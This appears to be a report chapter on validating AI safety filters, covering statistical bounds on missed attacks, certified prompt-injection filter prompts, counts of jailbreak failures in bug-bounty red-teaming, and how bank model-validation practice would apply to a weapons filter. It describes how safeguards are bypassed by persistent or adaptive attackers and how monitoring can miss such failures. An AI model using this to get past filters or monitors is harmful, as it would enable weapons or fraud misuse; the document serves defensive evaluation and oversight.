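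## What test results can and cannot prove before approval

An overseer who can't read a policy from a control's weights has to rely mostly on measured error, which comes from running the control on labelled messages and counting its mistakes. The count is exact for those messages, but the overseer has to approve the control for future ones. Under certain conditions, statistics can use the count to estimate the error rate on future messages, but both optimization and attackers tend to break those conditions.

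### The exact bound on missed attacks

Suppose a filter blocks all 300 harmful messages in a test. A filter that misses one harmful message in 200 would get the same result 22 per cent of the time, so the test doesn't show that the filter's miss rate is zero. It only rules out miss rates high enough to make a clean result unlikely.

The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out is the upper confidence bound. Jawad and colleagues use the exact version, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k misses among m harmful messages, the bound u is the solution of

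sum over j from 0 to k of C(m, j) × u^j × (1 − u)^(m − j) = β

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j messages out of m, so the left side is the probability of k or fewer misses when the true rate is u. The overseer chooses β, the acceptable risk that the bound is too low. For 95 per cent confidence, β is 0.05. With no misses in 300, the equation simplifies to (1 − u)^300 = 0.05, and u is 1.0 per cent. With three misses in 300, the measured rate is 1.0 per cent and the bound is 2.6 per cent.

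The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is. If many developers used it, their bounds would be too low at most one time in 20. This holds only if the test messages are independent random draws from the kind of traffic the filter will handle and the developer finalised the filter before seeing the results.

### What it costs to pick the best of twenty

A clean test result is weaker evidence when the same test data helped choose the prompt. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate prompts on 300 harmful messages, and each prompt misses 1 per cent of such messages in general. Each has a 4.9 per cent chance of missing none of the 300. If the results were independent, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one prompt missed none. The developer would naturally choose that prompt and report no misses, although it is no better than the other 19.

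The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the risk of error among the candidates. With 20 candidates, β falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the upper bound on the miss rate, given no misses in 300 trials, rises from 1.0 to 2.0 per cent. The correction is still valid when the candidates make similar mistakes, but it is then stricter than necessary.

A developer can also make up for the search by testing more. The table gives the number of harmful messages a control must block, without a miss, to support each bound with 95 per cent confidence.

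| Bound on the missed-attack rate | One control, fixed in advance | Best of 20 | Best of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57 | 86 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 | 895 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 | 8,983 |

Choosing among 20 candidates takes twice as much evidence as testing one, and choosing among 400 takes only three times as much. A developer can therefore search widely, provided it honestly reports how many candidates it tried. The count should include every version whose test result could have influenced the choice, such as a steering vector tried at another strength or a classifier tried at another threshold. No correction for the number of candidates is needed if the developer chooses the winner on one set of messages and tests it once on a fresh set.

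### Prompts that come with a certificate

Jawad and colleagues built this kind of accounting into the search for filter prompts. Many hosted language models return only a verdict, with no score to which a developer could apply a threshold, so the prompt is the main thing left to adjust. The problem they set is

maximize U(p) subject to R(p) ≤ α

where U(p) is the share of harmless messages that prompt p lets through, R(p) is its missed-attack rate, and α is the chosen limit. They used a fifth of each dataset to write prompts, three-fifths to certify them and the last fifth for a final test. A prompt is certified if its upper confidence bound is no higher than α. They worked at 90 per cent confidence, with limits of 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

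Their simpler procedure, CPS, creates all its candidates before it looks at the certification data:

1. It draws 20 random samples of the training data and runs the optimizer GEPA on each, which gives 20 prompts.
2. It counts each prompt's misses on the harmful certification messages and computes the bound with β = 0.10/20, or 0.005.
3. It discards every prompt whose bound is above the limit.
4. From the rest, it picks the prompt that lets through the most harmless messages. If no prompt is left, it returns nothing.

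A prompt's miss rate in the test therefore has to be well below the limit being certified. The Deepset dataset, which contains direct attempts to trick a system into ignoring its instructions, had 149 harmful certification messages. To certify a limit of 10 per cent, a prompt could miss at most five of them, or 3.4 per cent. BIPIA, which hides such attempts inside ordinary documents, had 903, and a prompt could miss about 7 per cent for the same limit.

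The other procedure, CRISP, continues to write prompts during certification. It starts from a hand-written prompt and produces up to two rewrites in each of 20 rounds. One is a rewrite of the certified prompt that blocks the fewest harmless training messages, and is meant to block even fewer. The other is a rewrite of the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks, and is meant to catch more.

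Each new prompt now depends on how earlier prompts did on the certification data, so dividing β by the number of prompts is no longer enough. CRISP restricts how much information about those data reaches the search. It first computes a bound from the training messages and rejects the prompt if that bound exceeds the limit. Otherwise, it computes a second bound from the certification messages. If the training bound is higher, CRISP returns only the fact that the check succeeded. If not, the check fails, and CRISP returns a rounded figure and deducts from a fixed budget.

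CRISP also divides the 10 per cent risk of error among all the sequences of results the search could have encountered. The first check gets 3.7 percentage points and the second gets 0.9. The twentieth gets less than 0.01 even if no check has failed, so later prompts need much stronger evidence.

The table below gives the results of the final test, in which two models ran the prompts. Each cell shows the missed-attack rate, then the false refusal rate, in per cent.

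| Prompt | BIPIA, GPT-4o mini | BIPIA, GPT-5.4 mini | Deepset, GPT-4o mini | Deepset, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 60 / 10 | 38 / 7 | 29 / 8 | 35 / 3 |
| ProTeGi (ordinary optimizer) | 19 / 20 | 15 / 22 | 7 / 5 | 11 / 1 |
| GEPA (ordinary optimizer) | 33 / 10 | 40 / 5 | 16 / 5 | 15 / 0 |
| MIPROv2 (ordinary optimizer) | 37 / 12 | 21 / 12 | 29 / 3 | 24 / 1 |
| CPS, limit 10% | 6 / 16 | none | none | none |
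| CRISP, limit 10% | 2 / 42 | 1 / 22 | 2 / 17 | 4 / 6 |
| CPS, limit 20% | 12 / 14 | none | 5 / 3 | 9 / 1 |
| CRISP, limit 20% | 11 / 14 | 14 / 15 | 13 / 5 | 5 / 1 |
| CPS, limit 30% | 25 / 12 | 17 / 14 | 16 / 4 | 15 / 0 |
| CRISP, limit 30% | 20 / 14 | 18 / 11 | 11 / 4 | 9 / 0 |

The hand-written prompt did badly, but it was only a few lines telling the model to block whatever "looks like an attack". A carefully written one might have done better. The ordinary optimizers maximize average performance, which doesn't always reduce missed attacks. On BIPIA with GPT-5.4 mini, GEPA's prompt missed slightly more attacks than the hand-written one but refused fewer harmless messages.

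Every certified prompt stayed within its limit in the final test, but CPS certified nothing in four of the twelve combinations of dataset, model and limit. Deepset had so few certification messages that it was hard to show a prompt met a 10 per cent limit. BIPIA had plenty of messages, so the more likely cause there is that GEPA never wrote a prompt that missed few enough attacks.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) distinguishes a certificate's validity, meaning that its bound holds, from its availability, meaning that the data allow at least one control to pass. With 149 harmful messages and 20 candidate controls, even a control that blocked every harmful message could not be shown to have a miss rate below 3.5 per cent at the 90 per cent confidence used here. A regulator who required a miss rate of at most 1 per cent on such data would therefore reject every control, however good.

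CRISP found a certified prompt in all twelve cases, but some of those prompts refused many harmless messages. At the 10 per cent limit on BIPIA with GPT-4o mini, the CRISP prompt refused 42 per cent of harmless messages, while the CPS prompt refused 16 per cent.

Jawad and colleagues also tried the procedures on two tasks that screen a model's answers, one for leaked system prompts and the other for private information. All three ordinary optimizers stayed under the 30 per cent limit on both tasks without a certificate. On the leak task, ProTeGi's prompt had the same false refusal rate as the CPS prompt and missed fewer attacks (15 per cent compared with 21 per cent). In such cases certification adds assurance without improving the filter.

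To check the guarantee, the researchers ran CRISP on 50 random divisions of BIPIA, with limits of 20 and 30 per cent on missed attacks. It certified a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 prompts stayed within their limits in the final test. The guarantee requires this only 90 per cent of the time, so the method is cautious. At the 20 per cent limit, the prompts missed 9 per cent of attacks on average, which suggests that CRISP could have refused fewer harmless messages and stayed within the limit.

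Limits of 10 to 30 per cent would be far too loose for a filter against weapons requests. The same mathematics works for a limit of 0.1 per cent, but a developer would need thousands of realistic harmful requests to test the filter.

### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee applies only to messages drawn from the same source as the certification data. It no longer applies if users start writing in another language, attackers change their habits, or the company replaces the model that runs the prompt. Nothing in the prompt or the test report would show that the guarantee had stopped applying, which is one reason banks keep comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes after they approve it.

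Nor does the guarantee cover people who try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), an attacker whose attempts each have a 1 per cent chance of success (p) has about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts (K). A control certified to miss 1 per cent of attacks could therefore work very well against careless users but give almost no protection against one persistent attacker. The paper adds that the formula need not describe attackers who adapt.

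Jawad and colleagues separately tested repeated attempts at the same attack. They took 30 attacks from BIPIA, prepared up to 100 altered versions of each, and counted an attack as successful if the filter passed any version. GEPA's prompt failed on 80 per cent of the attacks by the hundredth version, and MIPROv2's prompt reached 80 per cent by the fortieth. CRISP's prompt for the 10 per cent limit failed on no more than 7 per cent.

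This is encouraging, but 7 per cent of 30 is two attacks, and the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 20 per cent. CRISP also refused 42 per cent of harmless messages with the same dataset, model and limit, and a filter that refuses so much will be harder to get past. The altered versions were the same for every filter, so the test didn't include an attacker who learns from each refusal.

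An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups, as it did with LEDGER's playbooks, and Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that their rate may too. A test large enough for an overall bound can be too small for a single group. If only 15 of the 300 harmful test messages are in Swahili and the filter blocks them all, the bound for Swahili is 18 per cent. An overseer who wants a guarantee for each language needs enough harmful messages in each, and must also divide β among the languages.

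### Counting failures in red-teaming

The main evidence about attackers who learn comes from red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to make models protected by Anthropic's classifiers answer eight weapons-related questions. They counted a serious failure only when a single attack got answers to at least six of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer, so an attack that got full answers to five would not count.

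The researchers compared systems by the number of serious failures per thousand attempts. The intervals in the table treat every attempt as an independent trial.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
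| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The measured rate for the exchange classifier is about half that of the older pair, but their intervals overlap almost completely. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so a direct comparison is a better test. If both systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. The same comparison between the final system and the older pair gives 15 per cent. The counts alone don't establish that the newer designs are better, though they may well be, and there is good reason to expect it because they judge the answer together with the request.

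Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because attackers adjust each message after seeing the last one refused, so their attempts are not independent trials. The final system received 198,000 attempts in about 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour, so many were probably small variations on earlier ones. A thousand variations of one bad idea provide little more evidence than the first few. The number of participants and the number of distinct ideas they tried may be better measures of the test's strength than the number of messages.

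The chance of success also changes as attackers learn. One attack, which took its inventor a reported 100 hours, got the exchange classifier to let through answers to all eight questions. If everyone had stopped after 90 hours, the campaign would have recorded no such attack. Four attacks did the same to the older pair, after an average of 27 hours. These times suggest the newer design is harder to break, though a single attack is weak evidence and participants reported their own hours.

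Learning from failed attempts doesn't always help an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes an automated attacker that had ten turns and could see which earlier attempts had failed. In initial tests it did no better than ten independent repeats of its first turn. But optimizing the attacker's instructions raised its single-turn success rate from 20 to 26 per cent. Treating attempts as independent may be a fair approximation for a weak automated attacker, but it may not be for skilled people working for money.

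Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. They cite a well-known comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and another on 31 per cent. The first method had 392 tries at each request, while the second had one. A method that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

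Anthropic's campaigns also differed from one another, though less than that. For the last two systems in the table, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and marking schemes for practice, and paid more for attacks that worked on many questions. These changes could make serious failures more or less frequent. The campaigns also used three protected models, though the researchers believe this matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

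The number of attempts depends on the classifier too. The researchers counted only messages from users whose refusal rate was above 5 per cent, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. A stricter classifier would put more users above 5 per cent, which would increase the number of attempts and lower the failure rate without stopping any more attacks.

Errors in judging success can distort a comparison as well. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

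t × a + f × (1 − a)

where t is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and f is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers beat half the time, with a judge that is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each. For one system t is 0.76 and f is 0.16, which gives a measured rate of 46 per cent. For the other they are 0.90 and 0.30, which gives 60 per cent. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. Language models did the marking in Anthropic's campaigns, so an auditor should ask for their error rates on each system separately.

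### A clean record can depend on who was looking

Participants in the bounty programme found five serious failures in the cascade of two language models, but no single attack that got it to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, which are attacks that consistently get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's 569,000 attempts therefore showed what its participants could do under its rules, but did not establish an upper limit on what other people could do.

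Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that no red-teamer has yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system. That is good evidence that such attacks are hard to find, but the cascade had a similar record in the programme.

Anthropic reports that government bodies, outside organizations and its own teams attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers nevertheless found a bypass that led Anthropic to train a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the bypass also prompted US export controls. Failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence against the existence of techniques that unlock one kind of task. Similarly, the new classifier's success against Amazon's technique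 doesn't predict how well it will handle a different one.

Counting failures also treats them all alike. Anthropic has published a draft scale that grades cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. For example, a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from 2021, would have been serious before the flaw was public but would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A control with five failures at level 1 could therefore be safer than one with a single failure at level 4, and a grade can become outdated even if the control hasn't changed.

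### What the undecidability result proves

Since testing always leaves some doubt, a regulator might prefer to require a control that blocks everything forbidden and nothing else. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that such a control can exist if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can determine, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. The proof defines a policy as a set of forbidden texts and the control, or guard, as a program that always finishes with a verdict of "block" or "pass". It assumes that the language model could produce any finite text.

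The core of the proof is that a perfect guard would itself be an algorithm that decides whether something violates the policy, and any such algorithm could serve as a perfect guard. The theorem is interesting because some natural policies are undecidable. A program can enforce a ban on listed phrases by searching for them, but no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it would ever perform a harmful action.

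No guard can correctly decide for every program whether it is harmful. Given any program M, we can write a new program that runs M with its actions blocked, then does something harmful if M finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when M finishes, so a perfect guard could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. The same limit applies to a guard built from a language model, since a language model is also a program.

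For an undecidable policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, someone could add a list of corrections and make it perfect, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

These results don't show how often a guard errs in practice, because infinitely many texts can together make up a tiny share of a model's output. For any fixed pattern of use, some finite set of texts accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of what the model produces. A guard that passes only the permitted texts in that set would never miss a forbidden text and would wrongly block less than 0.1 per cent of outputs. Amer and colleagues show that such a guard exists for every policy, although no general method can build one for undecidable policies. The theorem doesn't apply directly to real models, because their maximum output length makes the number of possible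 texts finite. A perfect guard then exists in principle, but the theorem doesn't establish whether building it is feasible.

The theorem is therefore no excuse for a high missed-attack rate and no reason to dismiss a low one. It also doesn't rule out narrower guarantees, such as the proofs Kezins and colleagues attempted about a classifier's last step. If the policy forbids specific actions instead of texts, a monitor that can see and stop every action can enforce it perfectly. For example, a company could use such a monitor to prevent an AI agent from deleting files, without having to predict what the agent's code will do.

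Amer and colleagues also explain why a low average error can mislead when some users are hostile. Suppose attackers account for a share a of uses, succeed with probability s, and cause a loss of at least L when they succeed. The expected loss per use is then at least a × s × L, however accurate the guard is on everyone else's messages. With invented figures of one use in 100,000, a 10 per cent chance of success and a loss of $10 million, the expected loss is at least $10 per use.

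They advise policymakers to write rules about a text's meaning or effects as tolerated error rates, for a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker. No number of tests can confirm that a model will never help anyone make a weapon. But a developer can test whether a model's error rate stays within 1 per cent on a described class of requests, and can separately report what attackers with a stated level of skill, access and time managed to do.

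## How banks validate models, applied to a safety control

Banks approved models that nobody could fully explain long before AI companies did. A bank may use one model to predict which borrowers will repay and another to estimate how much it could lose in a bad week. If either is wrong, the bank may find out only after it has lent the money. US supervisors therefore encourage large banks to practise model risk management, which means validating, approving, monitoring and documenting their quantitative models. Bank supervisors have no such role at AI companies, but an overseer of safety controls can borrow the method, although some parts of it depend on evidence that AI companies don't have.

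### From credit scores to SR 11-7

Supervisors began with credit scoring in 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees large national banks, issued guidance on examining the models that score loan applicants. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued much broader guidance that they had developed together, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's number for it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another federal bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017.

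Supervisors worried that a model could be wrong, or that staff could use a sound model for a job it didn't suit. According to RiskTemplate's *AI Model Risk Management Checklist* (2026), SR 11-7 defined a model broadly, as a method that applied "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories" to turn data into quantitative estimates. Supervisors wanted banks to keep a list of their models, have people other than the developers validate them, and review each one at least once a year.

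They also wanted what they called effective challenge, meaning critical review by experts who can get a model changed. The reviewers need enough expertise to find a problem, enough independence to report it, and enough standing to make the bank fix it.

### What validators do under the 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge and ties the amount of work to a model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, measured, for example, by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help it meet regulations or manage its financial risks usually count as more material. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch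 for changes that would make it material.

Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* notes that validation still has the same three parts. The validator first assesses conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense. For a loan model, this might mean checking that a higher income lowers the estimated risk of default, or asking why the developers left a recent recession out of the data. For models where theory is little help, the agencies suggest interpretability measures or comparisons with other models.

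Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. Suppose a model estimates that each of 5,000 borrowers has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting within a year. The bank should then see about 100 defaults. If defaults were independent, the count would seldom differ from 100 by more than 20 through chance alone. A count of 140 would therefore be strong evidence that the model was too optimistic or that conditions had changed.

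Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, but a bank that urgently needs a model can start using it sooner if it restricts the model or monitors it more closely.

A bank also keeps an inventory with enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all its models together, since models that share data or assumptions may fail at the same time. It documents what reviewers recommended and how the developers responded. The bank may never see the code or training data of a model it buys from a vendor, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still encourages the bank to learn how the model works, monitor its results and justify any customization.

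The guidance is not compulsory, and the agencies say they won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### Which safety controls would count as models

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes this as narrower than the 2011 definition. It excludes simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic rules if no such theory underpins their design or use. According to a footnote, the principles apply to AI models except generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because these are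 "novel and rapidly evolving".

The agencies were not writing about chatbot safeguards, so placing them takes some interpretation:

| Control | Covered by SR 26-2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks the word "ricin" | No | It is a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it |
| Keyword list chosen by statistical analysis of labelled messages | Unclear | Statistics underpin its design, but it gives a verdict and not an estimate |
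| Linear probe | Probably | Its weights come from statistical training, it outputs a score, and it generates nothing |
| Classifier that outputs a score but was trained from a generative model | Unclear | Its origin is generative and its use is not |
| Language model acting as judge, with a written or optimized prompt | No | A generative model writes the verdict |
| Steering vector | No | It changes what a generative model writes and estimates nothing |

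On this reading, a bank that ran Anthropic's two-stage system would apply the guidance to the probe but might not apply it to the second-stage classifier, even though the final decision combines their scores. The guidance fits even the probe awkwardly, because the probe's inputs are the activations of a generative model. A validator who examined only what the guidance covers would check the probe's weights but not the activations they multiply. The agencies say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the scope. Still, a bank could scrutinize two filters with the same job and the same error rates very differently because of how their developers built them.

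A further problem is that SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas SR 11-7 included adverse consequences in general. Under a literal reading of the SR 26-2 definition, a weapons filter carries little model risk if its failures injure strangers but never cost the company money. Its exposure may also look small because it blocks only a tiny share of traffic. Anyone who applies the method to safety controls has to count harm to anybody and give the control's purpose more weight than the volume of traffic it affects.

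### Examiners' guides to generative AI

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that excluding generative AI left banks to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. A blog post from FINOS, an open-source finance organization, answered that laws such as those on fair lending still applied, so an AI system for loan decisions was now "regulated by a different set of authorities". That is true of lending, but fewer laws apply specifically to a filter that stops a bank's chatbot from helping a fraudster.

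State supervisors acted before the federal agencies did. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors announced, in a release carried by Targeted News Service, a framework to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the framework gives examiners optional questions, documents and risk tiers, and that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. The framework covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that attorneys general urged Congress later that month to reverse the federal agencies' approach to agentic AI.

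The OCC gave federal examiners of national banks their own framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, including the technology's future promise. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, leaving other AI to SR 26-2. AI helped prepare the document, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

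The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its central principle is that stronger controls may be appropriate where failure or misuse would do more damage. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This principle suits safety controls much better than the definition in SR 26-2, because even a keyword filter would get close attention if its failure would do serious damage.

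Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a cautious component on model risk, under which certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to how much harm a system could do, how fast it changes, whether it gives different answers to the same input, and how far it relies on an outside company's continually updated model. All of these factors apply to a filter that uses a language model as judge. For example, a validator who tests such a filter only once on each message could miss that it blocks a dangerous request only four times in five.

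Testing also depends on materiality. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Covering those rare events is important for safety controls. The OCC groups documentation and auditability with testing, vendor risk and internal audit under assurance, because all of them supply evidence that controls keep working. Before deployment, and after a material change, a bank may record what a system should and should not do, who can use it, which data it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. An auditor could compare each entry with the system's actual settings.

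The word "may" appears throughout because the framework imposes no requirements. Banks do not even have to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

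British and Canadian supervisors define models more broadly. The principles that Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published in 2023 include methods with qualitative output, so a filter that outputs only "block" or "pass" could qualify. Under these principles, banks should also consider similar checks for complex rule-based methods that influence important decisions, and should make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. Canada's bank supervisor expressly includes AI and machine learning in the definition of a model in its September 2025 guideline, which is due to take effect in May 2027. Under either text, banks would find it harder to exclude a language model acting as judge just because it is generative.

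### A validation file for a weapons filter

Suppose a company's chatbot handles a million exchanges a day, and ten of them seek real help with chemical weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and can block any of them on its own. A validation file modeled on the ones banks use might contain the following entries, in which all figures, like those above, are invented.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
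| Purpose and permitted use | Block exchanges that give real help with making chemical weapons. Approved for English text only. |
| Materiality | High, because a single missed exchange could contribute to deaths. |
| Conceptual soundness | A weighted sum of the chatbot's activations, averaged over 16 tokens. Reasons for the choice of examples, labels, averaging and threshold. Comparison with a larger classifier. |
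| Testing | Missed 30 of 600 harmful exchanges (5 per cent). Blocked 100 of 100,000 harmless ones (0.1 per cent). |
| Outcomes analysis | Each month, staff read 10,000 random exchanges that the probe passed. No misses found. |
| Monitoring | Staff investigate if daily blocks move more than a tenth from the usual 1,010. |
| Effective challenge | A chemist and two red-teamers from outside the development group, with power to delay release. |
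| Inventory | Owner, version, threshold, version of the chatbot, and other controls that share the same training labels. |
| Vendor components | An outside firm supplied the labels. Staff checked 500 of them. |

Several of these entries carry over easily from banking. The permitted-use entry gives a reviewer grounds to object if the company starts relying on the probe for Arabic. The inventory also records the threshold and chatbot version to which the test results apply.

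The check for conceptual soundness carries over in part to a learned safety control. A validator can object to a loan model in which higher income raises the estimated risk, but can't make a similar objection to 188,416 weights on unnamed activations. The validator can still question the human decisions behind the weights. SR 26-2 calls for documentation of assumptions, qualitative judgements and data selection, so the validator could ask who labelled the borderline exchanges and what other thresholds the developers considered.

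The comparison with a larger classifier is weak evidence if the probe learned from that classifier's scores and so copied its mistakes. Shared mistakes can also lead the company to underestimate its overall risk. Suppose the probe and the larger classifier each miss 5 per cent of attacks, and the company runs both, with either able to block. The pair would miss 0.25 per cent of attacks if their mistakes were independent, but still 5 per cent if they missed exactly the same ones. A validator who saw in the inventory that the two controls share labels would know not to multiply the two rates.

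### Outcomes that nobody sees

The outcomes analysis in this file is close to worthless, although it has the same form as a bank's. Suppose attackers find a new technique and the probe starts to miss half of the harmful exchanges instead of 5 per cent. The company's figures would hardly move:

| | Missing 5% of attacks | Missing 50% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges missed per day | 0.5 | 5 |
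| Exchanges blocked per day | about 1,010 | about 1,005 |
| Misses expected in the monthly sample | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the sample contains any miss | 0.5% | 5% |

Nearly all the blocked exchanges are harmless, so the number of blocks falls by only about five a day. That is well within ordinary daily variation, which would be around 32 even if every block were independent. The monthly sample would contain no misses 95 per cent of the time, so staff would wait 20 months on average to find the first one. Until then, they could truthfully record in the file that monitoring had found no problem.

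Reading the passed exchanges with the highest scores would help. Suppose half the misses are among the thousand highest-scoring exchanges that the probe passes each day. If staff read 10,000 of these each month, they would expect to find 2.5 misses when the probe worked as tested and 25 after the new technique spread. Banks do something similar with systems that flag possible money laundering, reviewing cases just below the threshold in what they call below-the-line testing. However, if an attack gave a dangerous exchange a score as low as that of a harmless one, staff would not read it.

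Outcomes are also hard to observe. When a borrower defaults, the bank knows that either its estimate of the risk was too low or it was unlucky. Staff who read a chatbot exchange can judge how dangerous the text is, but they seldom learn whether anyone used it. A user who got useful instructions might never act on them, and one who got a harmless-looking fragment might combine it with others from elsewhere. So the company's "outcomes analysis" compares the probe's output with a reviewer's judgment rather than with what the user did. This can expose many errors, but not those that the reviewers share.

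Banks have a milder version of this problem, since they never learn which of the applicants they refuse would have repaid. But they do see whether the people they accept repay, which regularly tests the model. A weapons filter gets no comparable evidence about the exchanges it passes.

### Attackers who respond to the control

A bank can test a loan model on borrowers from a later period than its training data. If the model does well, the bank has some reason to trust it next year, because most borrowers do not change their behaviour to defeat the model. Attackers do change their behaviour to defeat a safety control, and each refusal may help them choose their next attempt. Using the control can therefore make it less effective, even if nothing changes in the product or the wider world.

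Banks do have experience with opponents who adapt, such as fraudsters and money launderers. This makes the systems they use to comply with anti-money-laundering law a better precedent for safety controls than loan models are. In 2021 the agencies issued a separate statement on managing model risk in these systems, but the 2026 guidance supersedes it. Expectations should still be modest, because much successful laundering is never discovered, and a bank can count the suspicious payments it reports but not the ones it missed.

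The company should repeat the validation of the weapons filter whenever it replaces the chatbot, changes the threshold or learns of an attack that works, rather than on a fixed date. A change record would show whether it had done so. Between validations, staff could insert known attacks into the traffic to confirm that the probe still catches them. These tests would quickly reveal a software fault or a wrong setting, but not a new attack technique.

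Effective challenge should include attackers because reviewers need to understand new attack techniques. A statistician can check the calculations in the file without knowing how to hide a request inside a computer program. Reviewers also need freedom to go beyond the developers' test plan. Only experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models.

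Independence is harder to arrange. SR 26-2 puts more weight on the rigor of the review than on the validators' place in the organization, though it does mention conflicts of interest between developers and validators. This flexibility could suit a small company whose only experts work together, but it's risky for a control that could delay a valuable product, because the people best able to find a flaw may have the most to lose by reporting it.

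Delay can also cause harm. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, contrasts SR 11-7, which addressed the risk of using bad models, with SR 26-2, which also recognizes the risk of not using models. This point applies even more to safety controls. If attackers already know how to beat the old filter, waiting for a complete validation of its replacement could be worse than installing the replacement at once. The provision for urgent use seems right here, as long as someone sets a date for finishing the validation and the company temporarily limits the riskiest uses.

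### When validation becomes paperwork

Critics of model risk management complain that banks produce documents instead of finding bad models, and there is some evidence for this. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require small community banks to validate models every year, which suggests that some bankers or examiners had treated annual validation as a requirement. RiskTemplate's *OCC Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) calls SR 11-7 the field's "gospel" and advises banks to drop prescriptive requirements that no longer apply. RiskTemplate sells compliance templates, so it is not a neutral source, but its business also shows that banks will pay for ready-made forms.

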